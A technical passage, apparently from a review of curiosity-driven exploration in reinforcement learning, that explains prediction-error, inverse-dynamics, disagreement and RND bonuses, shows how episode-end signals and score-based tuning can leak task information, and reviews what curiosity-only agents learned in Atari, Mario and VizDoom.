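Fixing the variance also prevents the model from representing how uncertain each prediction is. Achiam and Sastry's networks output a variance along with each prediction. If the model predicts a feature with a σ of 0.1, an error of 0.4 adds 8 to the surprisal's error term, but with a σ of 1 the same error adds 0.08.

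They compared this surprisal with plain prediction error on five simulated control tasks with sparse task rewards. Without any bonus, the median score over ten runs was zero on every task. Surprisal gave good results on all five and clearly beat the alternatives, including plain prediction error, on the harder ones. To test whether the model's learning mattered, they also rewarded agents with the surprisal from a model that never trained. This solved the easiest task, getting a car up a hill, but failed on most of the others.

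These agents also received the task reward. Still, the results suggest that the squared error is a convenient simplification that can cost some performance.

### Why predicting the picture fails

The simplest features to predict are the pixels themselves. Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Predictive Models*, trained a forward model to predict raw Atari frames and found that the bonus was nearly the same at most time steps, so it gave the agent little direction.

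*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of an agent watching tree leaves move in a breeze to explain part of the problem. Modelling the breeze is hard, and predicting the pixel position of every leaf is harder still. The prediction error stays high, so the agent keeps watching the leaves even though they make no difference to it.

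For example, suppose the picture has 42 by 42 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Leaves cover 500 of the pixels, and the model is wrong about each by 0.2, so they add 500 × 0.2² = 20 to the squared error. A door that opens for the first time changes 60 pixels by 0.5 each and adds 60 × 0.5² = 15. After the agent has opened the door a few times, the model predicts the change and its error falls towards zero, while the leaves still add 20. An agent with this bonus would prefer the tree to the door from the start, and more strongly with experience.

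Pixel error also depends on how much of the screen something covers. A key the player needs to leave the room may be only a few pixels wide, while a change in the background affects thousands of pixels.

Stadie and colleagues tried to solve this by compressing each frame first. They trained an autoencoder on Atari frames and used the output of one of its inner layers as features. A small two-layer network then predicted the next frame's features from the current ones and the action. They divided its squared error by the largest error so far and by a term that grows with time, so the bonus shrinks over time as well as when predictions improve. They added this bonus to the game's reward.

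With an autoencoder trained in advance, the agent scored 649 in *Frostbite*, against 369 without the bonus. In *Q\*bert* it scored 3,291, against 4,649 without. The background in *Q\*bert* changes colour after the first level, and the forward model couldn't adapt quickly, so nearly every state earned the same bonus again. An autoencoder learns to rebuild the whole picture, so its features have to include the background even when it doesn't matter to the player.

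### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

To decide which changes a bonus should respond to, Pathak and colleagues sort the things that can change the agent's observations into those it controls, those it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as a car with another driver), and those it neither controls nor is affected by (such as moving leaves). Good features should represent the first two groups and leave out the third.

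Nobody has to draw up this list for each game. Their method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module or ICM, learns features by training a network to work out which action the agent took. It has three parts:

- The encoder turns an observation into a list of features. In their version, an observation is four consecutive greyscale frames of 42 by 42 pixels, and the list has 288 numbers.
- The inverse model receives the features from before and after a step and estimates the probability of each possible action.
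- The forward model receives the features from before the step and the action, and predicts the features after it.

For example, suppose one picture shows the agent in the corridor's second cell and the next shows it in the third. To work out that the agent moved right, a network needs the agent's position in each picture. The lamp doesn't help, because it turns on and off at random whichever way the agent moves. Training on this problem therefore pushes the encoder to represent position, with no pressure to represent the lamp. The forward model predicts only these features, so changes in the lamp should cause little or no error.

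The inverse model's loss, L_I, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the agent took. In VizDoom the agent has four actions, so giving each the same probability results in a loss of −log 0.25, or 1.39, while giving the right action a probability of 0.7 results in a loss of 0.36. The forward model's loss, L_F, is half the squared error of its prediction, so it is 0.125 for the step with a squared error of 0.25. The bonus is L_F multiplied by a scaling factor η.

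Training combines everything into one objective:

minimise −λ·E[Σ r] + (1 − β)·L_I + β·L_F

Here E[Σ r] is the agent's expected total reward. When curiosity is the only reward, this is the expected total bonus. The number λ sets the weight of the reward relative to the two losses, and β divides the weight between the losses. Pathak and colleagues use λ = 0.1 and β = 0.2, which gives the inverse loss four times the weight of the forward loss. With L_I = 0.36 and L_F = 0.125, the two losses contribute 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.125, or about 0.31.

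The forward loss alone could not train the encoder, because an encoder that output 288 zeros for every picture would make the next features perfectly predictable, and the bonus would disappear. The inverse loss prevents this, because identical features contain no information about the action.

Training also changes the policy to increase the forward model's prediction error and changes the forward model to reduce it. The agent learns to take steps that the model predicts badly, the model trains on those steps, and those steps stop earning a reward.

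### What the inverse model leaves out

Training an inverse model only partly achieves the sorting that Pathak and colleagues want. A car with another driver can end the game, but its position rarely helps identify which button the player just pressed, so the encoder may ignore the car even though it can affect the agent. Burda and colleagues note more generally that these features may omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

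The sorting also brings a judgement about what matters into a bonus that is supposed to be independent of the task. The judgement is weak, since it isn't specific to keys, points or exits, but it implies that moving a lever matters more than the movement of leaves, and most designers would agree. By the fidelity standard, a bonus based on inverse features is therefore slightly closer to the designer's ranking than one based on pixels.

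Pathak and colleagues compared ICM with a version that has no inverse model and predicts pixels. In a nine-room VizDoom map, the agent earned a task reward of 1 for finding a vest within 2,100 steps. When it started 270 steps from the vest, both versions learned the task at a similar speed, while an agent without a bonus failed. When it started 350 steps away, the pixel version never succeeded, and ICM reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, presumably two out of three, since each method had only three runs.

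When the agent started each episode in a random place, the pixel version did worse than ICM. Pathak and colleagues suggest that the variety of wall textures made pixels harder to predict. They also replaced the bonus with random numbers, and none of those agents reached the vest. So a varying reward wasn't enough, and the agent needed a bonus connected to what it had learned.

### Four feature spaces compared

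Those VizDoom agents received a task reward, and the only alternative to inverse features was pixels. Burda and colleagues compared four kinds of features on agents trained on curiosity alone. They argue that good features should meet three criteria:

- Compact: the features are few and leave out irrelevant parts of the picture, which makes them easier to predict.
- Sufficient: they contain everything important. Otherwise the agent may earn nothing for exploring something that matters.
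- Stable: the same picture always gives the same features. The bonus already shifts as the forward model learns. If the features shift too, a familiar picture can become surprising again only because the encoder has changed.

Pixels are one of the four kinds of features. Random features are the output of a fixed random network, like the target in RND. Inverse-dynamics features come from training an inverse model, as in ICM. The fourth kind comes from a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each picture into the mean and variance of a normal distribution and learns to reconstruct the picture from a sample of that distribution. The forward model uses the mean as its features.

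Unlike RND's predictor, a forward model trained on random features receives only the previous picture and the action, and has to predict the random network's output for the next picture. It will therefore keep making errors on the lamp, while RND's predictor does not.

Burda and colleagues rate the four like this:

| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
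| Random | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Inverse-dynamics | Yes | Maybe | No |
| VAE | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the four clearly meets all three criteria. Training the encoder in advance and then freezing it would make learned features stable, but this requires frames from all over the game. Stadie and colleagues pre-trained their autoencoder on frames from a randomly acting agent, but such an agent mostly supplies frames from near the start of the game.

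Burda and colleagues tested all four on eight Atari games and *Super Mario Bros.*, with three runs for each setting. The agents received neither the game's score nor a signal that a game had ended, and the researchers used the score only to measure the result. Pixels did badly in every game. The researchers suggest that a good forward model is hard to learn from pixels, and that small irrelevant details may dominate the errors. VAE features did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features and were somewhat unstable in training, so the researchers dropped them from the larger experiments.

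They then trained agents with random features and with inverse-dynamics features on 48 Atari games. Agents using inverse-dynamics features scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the games, and agents using random features did so in 70%. Agents using inverse-dynamics features outscored those using random features in 55% of the games, or about 26 of the 48. Tossing a coin for each game would often produce a similar split, so the experiment doesn't show that either kind of feature is better for training.

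Random features did surprisingly well, given that nothing trains them to represent the game. Burda and colleagues offer two explanations. The features are stable, which gives the forward model a fixed target, and Atari screens may be simple enough for a random network to preserve most of what matters. If so, random features should do worse in visually richer environments. Inverse-dynamics features carried over better than random features to new *Mario* levels, which is a hint of this, but Burda and colleagues say that it needs testing on more environments.

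### Disagreement among several models

Prediction error mixes reducible and irreducible uncertainty. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, instead train five forward models on the agent's experience and give the agent a bonus based on how much the models' predictions differ.

The idea comes from active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a person should label next. One method trains a committee of classifiers and has the person label the examples on which they disagree most. Pathak and colleagues apply the same idea to choosing actions. Each of their five networks starts with different weights and trains on its own random sample of the agent's experience. The networks all learn to make nearly the same prediction where data are plentiful, but their predictions depend on their different starting weights and samples where data are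 scarce.

The bonus is the variance of the predictions:

bonus = average over models of ‖fₖ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

where fₖ is the prediction of model k and f̄ is the average of all the predictions. Suppose three models predict (0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.2). The average is (0.3, 0.4), the squared distances from it are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04, and the bonus is about 0.027. If the actual outcome is (0.6, 0.2), training moves all three predictions towards it, and the bonus falls towards zero.

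Unlike prediction error, this bonus can be zero when the models are wrong. If all three models had predicted (0.2, 0.5), each would have had an error of 0.25, but the bonus would have been zero. The bonus therefore doesn't reward mistakes that the models share. On the other hand, when the outcome is random, the best prediction is the average outcome. With enough data all the models learn to predict it, so the bonus disappears although the errors remain. For the lamp, all five models would settle on 0.5.

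Pathak and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent for variation in the models' errors instead of their predictions, and it did significantly worse. Suppose the actual outcome is (0.6, 0.2), and one model predicts (0.2, 0.5) while another predicts (1.0, −0.1). Both squared errors are 0.25, so the errors don't vary even though the predictions are far apart.

Pathak and colleagues checked whether disagreement does as well as other bonuses on the standard Atari games, which have little randomness. They trained agents on the bonus alone and used the game's score to measure exploration. In most games, disagreement did as well as or slightly better than ICM and prediction error with random features.

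### Computing the bonus before acting

The disagreement formula does not contain x′, so the agent can compute the bonus for an action without taking it. With prediction error, the agent must act and observe the result before it can compute the bonus.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy receives only the size of the reward. Because the disagreement bonus is a known function of the action, Pathak and colleagues could calculate which change in the action would increase it and adjust the policy directly. They tested this on a real robot arm that could push or grasp objects on a table. After 700 interactions, about 67% of its actions made contact with objects it had never encountered, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm trained on prediction error with ordinary reinforcement learning. The two trained arms differed in both the bonus and the training method, so the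 result doesn't show how much the bonus contributed. The method also worked only over short horizons, because the models had to predict every step.

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) extends this to longer sequences. Its agent, Plan2Explore, practises on imagined sequences of steps in a world model, a learned, compressed simulator of the environment. At each imagined step, five small networks predict the features of the next image, and the reward is how much their predictions disagree. The agent can therefore plan a route to a place it expects to be novel, whereas an agent rewarded for past errors tends to return to places that were novel when it last visited.

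Sekar and colleagues also give disagreement a theoretical justification. An efficient explorer should choose the action whose result it expects to learn most from. They measure this by the expected information gain, which is the total uncertainty about the next observation minus the part that would remain if the agent knew the correct model:

information gain = H(next | state, action) − H(next | model, state, action)

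H is entropy. Suppose half of the models initially predict that the lamp is always lit, and the other half predict that it is always dark. The total uncertainty is one bit. Each model's own prediction has zero entropy, so the second term is zero and the agent can expect to gain one bit by looking. After many visits, every model gives even odds. The total is still one bit, but the second term is now also one bit, so the expected gain is zero.

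Their networks, like most forward models, output only a prediction, with a fixed variance around it. The second term is then the same for every action, so the agent only has to maximise the first. The first term has no simple formula, but it grows as the networks' predictions move apart, so Sekar and colleagues use the variance of the predictions instead. Disagreement therefore approximates information gain, but only about the average outcome, because the networks don't learn how widely outcomes vary.

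### Simple against elaborate bonuses

Each of these methods makes plain prediction error more complex, for example by adding an inverse model or using several networks instead of one. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such additions help. As part of a comparison of 24 bonuses, it put simple and elaborate versions into the same agent, which learns a world model and practises inside it.

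The agent first explored with only the bonus as its reward. Keller and colleagues then kept the world model and the stored experience, gave the agent a new policy and trained it on a task with its own reward. They compared its return with that of an agent trained from scratch for the same number of task steps. The gain is the difference between the two returns, as a percentage of the return of an agent trained on the task in the usual way. If the usual agent scores 100 and the agent trained from scratch scores 30, a gain of 17.7% means the agent that explored first scores 47.7.

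The gain is an average over nine settings. In three, a simulated walker learned to run using readings from its own joints. In three more, it learned from camera images, and the last three used the game Craftax. The three settings in each group differed in how the world model learned to represent observations.

| Bonus | How it works | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction error | Error in predicting the world model's next state | +17.7% |
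| ICM | Adds features from an inverse model | +12.8% |
| C-TeC | Compares the current step with a state sampled from later on | +0.8% |
| Disagreement | Variance among five models' predictions | +19.8% |
| MAX | Also compares how uncertain each model is | +18.0% |
| CIG | Allows for what earlier steps in the plan would already reveal | +10.7% |
| RND | Error in copying a fixed random network | +20.1% |
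| Never Give Up | Multiplies RND by novelty within the current episode | +23.8% |

Extra feature learning and more elaborate measures of uncertainty did not improve the average. Plain prediction error did better than ICM and C-TeC, and disagreement did better than MAX and CIG. The exception is Never Give Up, which adds a short-term memory of what the agent has already encountered. The other bonuses in the table lack this memory.

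The result for ICM is consistent with the VizDoom experiments. In 2017, ICM's encoder had to extract useful features from raw frames, and the alternative was to predict pixels. In the 2026 experiments, all the bonuses used the state of a world model that had already learned to summarise its observations. Plain prediction error therefore already had good features, and the inverse model had much less to add. Keller and colleagues likewise conclude that the world model's own state is sufficient for curiosity bonuses.

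The small differences in the table are weak evidence. The nine settings come from only two environments, the walker and Craftax, and plain prediction error, disagreement and RND differ by at most 2.4 percentage points. Keller and colleagues also warn that the versions differ in their features, estimation methods and settings, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of complexity. The gain measures how well an agent learns a task after exploring, so a bonus could do well without producing useful behaviour during exploration.

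## Setting up the run so that no hint of the task gets in

Removing the task reward does not remove every hint of the task. The rule for when a game ends, the permitted actions, the adjustable settings and the choice of game can each favour the behaviour that the task reward would have encouraged. The best-documented example is the signal that a game is over.

### The end-of-episode signal

A game emulator sends a signal, often called "done", when an episode ends. Standard learning algorithms stop the return there, so rewards from the next game don't count. This makes sense for a score, which starts again from zero. But when the agent learns from a bonus, stopping the return penalizes dying, because the agent loses every bonus it could have earned afterwards.

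In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues give an example of how much a reward for staying alive can reveal about the task. The agent earns 1 for every time step it is alive and 0 when it dies. This reward doesn't depend on points, but it is enough for a high score in *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks and loses a life when the ball gets past. To stay alive, the agent has to keep hitting the ball, and the ball breaks the bricks. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that never dies has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while an agent that will die in 50 steps has a return of 39.5.

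Squared prediction errors and count bonuses are never negative, so with an episodic return they act partly like a reward for staying alive. An agent could score well because it had learned to survive, and an experimenter could mistake this for a result of curiosity. A reward that is always negative teaches the agent to end the game as fast as it can.

Researchers who train agents to imitate experts have met the same problem. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, identified a hidden bias in these methods' rewards. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) traces it to the final state, whose reward is implicitly zero. The agent therefore gains by continuing when rewards are positive and by stopping when they are negative. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a three-state test for the bias. The agent can alternate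 between two states until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so an algorithm that always prolongs episodes does well in the first version and badly in the second, regardless of what it has learned.

Many Atari games also give the player several lives (five in *Montezuma's Revenge*), and some researchers end a training episode whenever the agent loses one. *Dopamine* (2018) reports that this improves performance in some of the simpler games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) notes that it can teach an agent to avoid death but can also hurt its performance, and recommends using only the game-over signal. For an agent trained on curiosity alone, ending the return at every lost life would reveal more about the task than ending it at game over.

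### How the non-episodic return works

Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-game signal and used a non-episodic return, which keeps counting rewards past the end of the game. The last screen of one game leads to the first screen of the next, as if the player had walked through a door.

Removing the end-of-game signal requires only a small change to the algorithm. The agents train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that updates the policy after each short stretch of play. PPO also trains a value function, a network that estimates the return from any screen, and uses it to estimate the return after the stretch ends. PPO normally sets the value after a game over to zero, but without the signal it uses the value of the new game's first screen.

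A short calculation shows what this does to the cost of dying. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent is at the edge of the area it has explored, where it expects a bonus of 0.1 at every step. Its return there is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. If it dies, it has to replay 100 familiar steps that pay only 0.01 each before it is back at the edge. The return from the start of the game is therefore

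0.01 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) + 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 10 ≈ 0.63 + 3.66 = 4.29

An agent that dies loses all 10 with an episodic return and 5.71 with a non-episodic one. The 5.71 loss comes entirely from the 100 dull steps, so if the opening of the game also gave a reward of 0.1 per step, the agent would lose nothing by dying with the non-episodic return. An agent stuck in a dead end that gave 0.01 per step forever, worth 1 in total, would gain 3.29 by dying. Burda and colleagues found that agents did avoid dying, because it sent them back to a part of the game they could already predict.

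The non-episodic return also changes which risks are worth taking. In the paper that introduced RND, Burda and colleagues describe a player who wants to try a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. Suppose the attempt succeeds one time in five, the room is worth 20, and staying on safe ground is worth 5. If failure ends both the game and the return, the attempt is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the player should stay on safe ground. If failure leads to a new game worth 4.29, the attempt is worth 4 + 0.8 × 4.29, or about 7.4, so the player should try it.

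The same rule would cause trouble with a task reward because, as Burda and colleagues point out, an agent could collect a reward near the start, get a game over on purpose and repeat this endlessly. So when they combine the two rewards, they keep the task reward episodic, make the bonus non-episodic and estimate the value of each separately.

An episodic bonus, which measures novelty only within the current episode, is different from an episodic return. Never Give Up, for example, uses a memory that starts empty in every game. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) contrasts such bonuses with global ones, which compare a state with everything the agent has experienced. Resetting the memory at game over lets the agent earn the bonus for the opening of the game again, which changes how dying affects its reward even if the return is non-episodic.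 Removing the game-over signal from the return is then not enough, because the bonus still depends on it.

### *Montezuma's Revenge* without the score

Burda and colleagues trained RND agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* with no task reward. They compared an episodic return with non-episodic returns at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999, with five runs per setting. They recorded the average score per game and the number of rooms the agent found over the whole run, but used neither for training.

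The non-episodic agents did best on both measures. They found more rooms with a discount factor of 0.999 than with 0.99, and one run found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Four of the five runs at 0.999 reached a best score of 6,700. The 2016 pseudo-count agent, which also learned from the game's reward but trained for far fewer frames, found 15 rooms and had a best score of 6,600.

A higher discount factor should help when the next new room is far away, because a bonus 500 steps ahead keeps 61% of its value at 0.999 but only 0.7% at 0.99. The evidence for this is weak, though. Burda and colleagues say later in the same paper that the discount factor's effect in this experiment was not significant. In runs that also used the task reward, a discount factor of 0.999 for the bonus gave worse results than 0.99.

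The comparison between episodic and non-episodic returns is more informative, because the signal that an episode has ended can help or hurt the agent. In *Breakout*, an agent with a reason to stay alive also has a reason to play well. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to jump over skulls and cross disappearing bridges to get anywhere new, and an agent that loses all future reward by dying may become too cautious to try. Removing the signal in that game both took away a hint about the task and improved exploration.

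The average score rose for part of the training but did not stay high. The agent has to pick up keys and open doors to reach new rooms, and the game awards points for both, so the score goes up as the agent explores, even though the points are not part of its reward. Once the agent has picked up the same key many times, the bonus for doing so fades, while the game still awards the same points. The agent then has no reason to keep picking up the key, so it moves on to something else.

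The best score and the room count record what the agent reached at some point during the run, and the room count can never fall. Neither measures what the final policy does reliably.

### Keeping a shrinking reward learnable

A bonus that fades is harder to learn from than a fixed reward, because the value function has to predict returns that keep changing. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues list the settings they used to keep training stable:

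- Reward normalisation: they rescale the bonus in the same way as for RND. Without this, if typical returns fell from 10 to 0.1 during training, a value function fitted to the early returns would be wrong by a factor of 100.
- Advantage normalisation: the advantage of an action is how much better it turned out than the value function had estimated, and PPO makes actions with high advantages more likely. In each batch, they shift and rescale the advantages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Advantages of 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03 become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and so would advantages ten times as large. Small bonuses late in training can then still change the policy.
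- Observation normalisation: they rescale the observations much as RND does, but with averages taken only from 10,000 steps of random play. This also makes the features differ less from one game to another.
- Parallel copies: as with RND, they usually run 128 copies of the game at once, which makes training much more stable. With 128 steps from each copy, every update uses 16,384 steps of play.

Other researchers have confirmed some of these choices. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) reports that fixed multipliers from 0.001 to 1 did not work well in place of reward normalisation, because the scale of the bonus changes during training. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) uses RND's reward normalisation and optionally sets below-average bonuses to zero, so that the agent concentrates on the parts of the environment it predicts worst.

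Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *RLeXplore*, tested eight bonuses on *Super Mario Bros.* without the task reward, changing one setting at a time, with ten runs of 10 million steps each. RND scored zero when they only divided the pixel values by 255 instead of normalising them with a running mean and standard deviation. They concluded that almost all the bonuses need some form of reward normalisation. But their best settings for *Mario* use none for ICM, RND or disagreement, so the need for it seems to depend on the bonus.

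*DEIR* (2023) reports that advantage normalisation sped up learning in MiniGrid, a set of small grid-world puzzles. In ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, normalisation helped early exploration but sometimes left the policy stuck in a poor strategy.

Normalisation can also change what the agent can learn from the end-of-episode signal. *DEIR* subtracts the average bonus before dividing, which makes every below-average bonus negative. With an episodic return, this would give the agent a reason to end an episode early when its bonuses are low, whereas only dividing would give it a reason to survive.

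### Settings and results chosen by score

The statistics used in normalisation come from the agent's own experience, so they don't contain the score. But the researcher who chooses the settings can look at the score. Yuan and colleagues picked the best settings for each bonus by the return its agents earned in *Mario*. This suited their aim of finding out how much such details matter, but it means the score influences the result even though no agent receives it. This is a small version of the optimal reward problem, in which researchers try out candidate rewards and keep the one whose agents do best.

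Picking the setting with the best score also inflates results. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and each gives a score that varies by chance around 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The best of the ten will score about 131 on average, so an experimenter who reports only that score will report an improvement that does not exist.

Settings chosen on one game may not suit others. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tuned several bonuses, including pseudo-counts, ICM and RND, by their final score in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agents all used the same learning algorithm and received the game's reward as well as the bonus. The bonuses clearly helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but on five of the six hard-exploration games they did no better than ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random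 action some of the time and otherwise the one it currently rates best. Pseudo-counts also did worse than ε-greedy on most of the easier games. Their version of RND left out some techniques from the original paper, which may have held it back.

The usual safeguard is to tune the settings on some games and test on others. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari benchmark, used five games for tuning and 50 others for testing. Machado and colleagues recommend the same approach but found that researchers applied it inconsistently. Burda and colleagues do not describe such a split in the large-scale study, but they report using one learning rate in every environment and changing the other settings only minimally, which limits how closely they could have fitted the settings to any one game.

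Choosing the agent's best checkpoint, a saved copy of its networks from some point in training, uses the score just as choosing settings does. The large-scale study mostly reports average scores throughout training and shows the best scores separately, but its main result still depends on when the score is measured. Agents using inverse-dynamics features beat a random agent in 75% of the Atari games by one count, but in about 71% by another that covers most of the training period.

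### Actions, opponents and the choice of game

An Atari joystick allows 18 actions, but *Freeway* needs only up, down and staying still. Many researchers give the agent only the actions that have an effect in the game. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) instead uses the full set, following Machado and colleagues, and notes that for some games the reduced set differs between versions of the standard software.

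The set of actions an agent is given can hint at the goal as well as simplify the game. In *Mario*, the goal is to move right. If four of seven allowed button combinations move right, one moves left and two do neither, an agent that chooses at random will press right four times as often as left. Yuan and colleagues used a set of seven actions for *Mario*. The two papers by Burda and colleagues do not state which set their Atari agents had. However, the large-scale study compares a curious agent with a random one, which controls for much of this effect if both have the same actions.

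The screen image can also hint at the task. Most Atari games display the score, so scoring a point changes what the agent sees and may earn it a small bonus. Neither paper lists covering the score among its preprocessing steps. The effect is probably small because the digits take up few pixels, but it has not been ruled out.

In two-player games, the opponent may account for part of the result. The computer player in *Pong* follows a fixed program that returns the ball, so long rallies may be partly due to that program. Burda and colleagues controlled for this by having curiosity-trained agents play both sides, and the rallies still grew longer.

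The choice of game gives the hint that is hardest to remove. Commercial games reward players with new rooms, levels and enemies as they progress, so an agent that looks for new things will often make progress by accident. Burda and colleagues suggest this as a reason for their results. Yuan and colleagues chose *Mario* because exploring it well "strongly correlates with task performance". This makes *Mario* a convenient test of exploration, but a high score in it is weak evidence that curiosity leads to useful behaviour elsewhere.

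Machado and colleagues defend Atari games as free of experimenter's bias because an independent party developed them. Nobody designed the games to make curious agents look good, but their designers wanted to keep human players curious, and testing more games of the same kind doesn't remove that influence. The large-scale study covered 54 environments, including two simulated robots, and reports the games in which curiosity did worse than random play, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*. This guards against picking only the successes, though most of the environments are still commercial games.

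### A checklist for claims of "no reward"

- Does the return continue past the end of a game? If not, the paper should also report the score of an agent that earns a constant reward for staying alive.
- Does losing a life end the episode, or does the bonus start afresh with each new game? Either one brings the end-of-episode signal back in.
- How did the researchers choose the settings? If they used the score, look for results on games they did not tune on.
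- Is the reported score an average at the end of training, the best of the run, or the best of several runs?
- Which actions could the agent take, and how well does a random agent do with the same ones?
- Does the screen show the score, and if so, did the researchers cover it?
- Is there a scripted opponent, and did the researchers also test the agent without it?
- How did the researchers choose the environments, and do they report the ones where curiosity failed?

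## What agents trained on curiosity alone learned to do

In 2017, Pathak and colleagues trained ICM agents in VizDoom and *Super Mario Bros.* with no task reward. To their knowledge, they were the first to show an agent learning to navigate in three dimensions, or to play a game, from raw images without any reward from the game. They measured how much of the map the VizDoom agent covered and how far the *Mario* agent got.

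### Corridors in *Doom* and the first level of *Mario*

In VizDoom, the agent learned to walk along corridors and from room to room. In many 2,100-step episodes it crossed the whole map, although the farthest rooms are more than 250 steps away by the shortest route. An agent that acted at random often got stuck against a wall. The published evidence is three maps of sample episodes for the curious agent and two for the random one, and it doesn't include the average number of rooms visited.

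In *Mario*, the agent learned to get through more than 30% of the first level. It also learned to kill or dodge enemies, though it earned no direct reward for doing so. Pathak and colleagues suggest that an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the level, which soon becomes familiar, so it has to survive to keep earning bonuses. However, Burda and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that earlier work without task rewards had overlooked how much information the end-of-episode signal gives an agent. If the 2017 agent's return ended at death, that alone would have taught it to avoid enemies.

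The agent covered an average distance of 711 on the first level, in the game's own units. Only half of its attempts got past 200, and just over a third got past 600. For the average to reach 711, the attempts that passed 600 must have averaged at least about 1,470. The agent therefore tended either to stop early or to go a long way.

The agent got stuck at a pit 38% of the way through the level. Clearing the pit takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent had 14 actions to choose from at each press, so even 15 presses allow about 10¹⁷ sequences. An agent that falls into the pit dies and earns nothing more, so it has no evidence that the level continues on the other side. Curiosity gives an agent a reason to go on from a new place it has reached, but it does little to help the agent make a difficult jump for the first time.

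### Fifty-four environments

The following year, Burda and colleagues tested curiosity alone much more widely, in 52 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robots and a two-player version of *Pong*. They also used two 3D mazes, but the results they report for those come from agents that also received a task reward. The bonus was the squared error of a forward model, and the agents learned with PPO and a non-episodic return. Most of the results are averages of three runs. The baseline was an agent that acted at random.

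In most of the 48 Atari games, the score rose during training even though the agent never received it. According to the paper's main text, the curious agent with inverse-dynamics features outscored a random agent in 75% of the games (36), and the one with random features did so in 70% (about 34). The main text doesn't say at what point in training this comparison applies. The appendix gives lower figures of 71% (about 34 games) and 67% (about 32), which it says hold for most of training. The figures may differ because in some games the curious agent overtook the random one only late in training.

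If curiosity made no difference, each game would be like a coin toss, and the curious agent would beat the random agent in about 24 of the 48. It would win 34 or more by luck less than once in 200 tries, so either count is strong evidence of an effect. The counts don't show how large the effect is, because a win by one point is treated the same as a win by thousands.

In *Breakout*, a curiosity bonus can raise the game score even though the agent never receives the score as a reward. Each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points. The more bricks the agent hits in a row, the more complicated the remaining pattern becomes, and the harder it is to predict. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. An agent rewarded for prediction errors therefore gains from hitting bricks and staying alive, which also earns points.

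### More levels, a juggler, an ant and a long rally

In *Mario*, Burda and colleagues trained their agent about 100 times as long as the 2017 agent, and it passed several levels. They then increased the number of parallel copies of the game from 128 to 2,048, and the new agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The researchers compared the two agents after the same number of updates, so at every point the larger run had used 16 times as much experience. They say their claim isn't about learning from little data. They conclude that curious agents will probably improve as the underlying learning algorithms do.

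The paper doesn't report how often the final policy gets through all 11 levels.

The juggling task was a simulated table game with one paddle removed and a second ball added. The agent learned from the image alone and had 25 possible movements, which combined five options in each of two directions. It learned to intercept and strike balls that came into its area, and the number of bounces rose during training.

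The second robot was a simulated "ant" on a track, with eight controllable joints. The ant is usually rewarded for progress along the track, but a curious agent has no reason to follow it and could walk in any direction, which made the result hard to measure. Burda and colleagues report that a walking-like behaviour emerged and refer readers to a video, one of those they published for all 54 environments. The video lets readers check the claim, but it is weaker evidence than a score because viewers have to decide what counts as walking.

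In two-player *Pong*, one network controlled both paddles, with shared early layers and a separate output for each side. Because the score isn't a useful measure when the agent plays both sides, the researchers measured how long each game lasted. The games, and therefore the rallies, grew longer until they exceeded what the emulator could handle. After a certain number of steps, the program starts cycling randomly through background colours and stops responding to the controls, and the agent's play collapsed.

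In *Pong*, the same network controlled both paddles and learned from the same kind of bonus, so it had no incentive to make one paddle beat the other. The agent learned to keep the ball in play, which is only part of playing the game well.

### Where the score did not follow

In ordinary *Pong* against the computer player, too, the games grew longer while the score levelled off. Burda and colleagues conclude that the agent was maximising bounces rather than points. The *Pong* score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when one side has 21. An agent that misses every ball therefore scores −21, but so does one that returns the ball fifty times before losing each point, though it is clearly more skilled.

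A long rally earns a larger curiosity bonus than a quick winning shot, even though the winning shot is better for the score. A designer who wants the agent to win would therefore consider prolonging rallies a failure, but it would be a success for one who wants a practice partner.

In other games, curiosity led to worse results than random play, as in *Atlantis*, in which the player shoots down ships attacking a city, and *Ice Hockey*. In some games the curious agent behaved almost randomly, and in others it seemed to minimise its score. The agents beat random play in 70% to 75% of the 48 games and failed to do so in the other 12 to 14.

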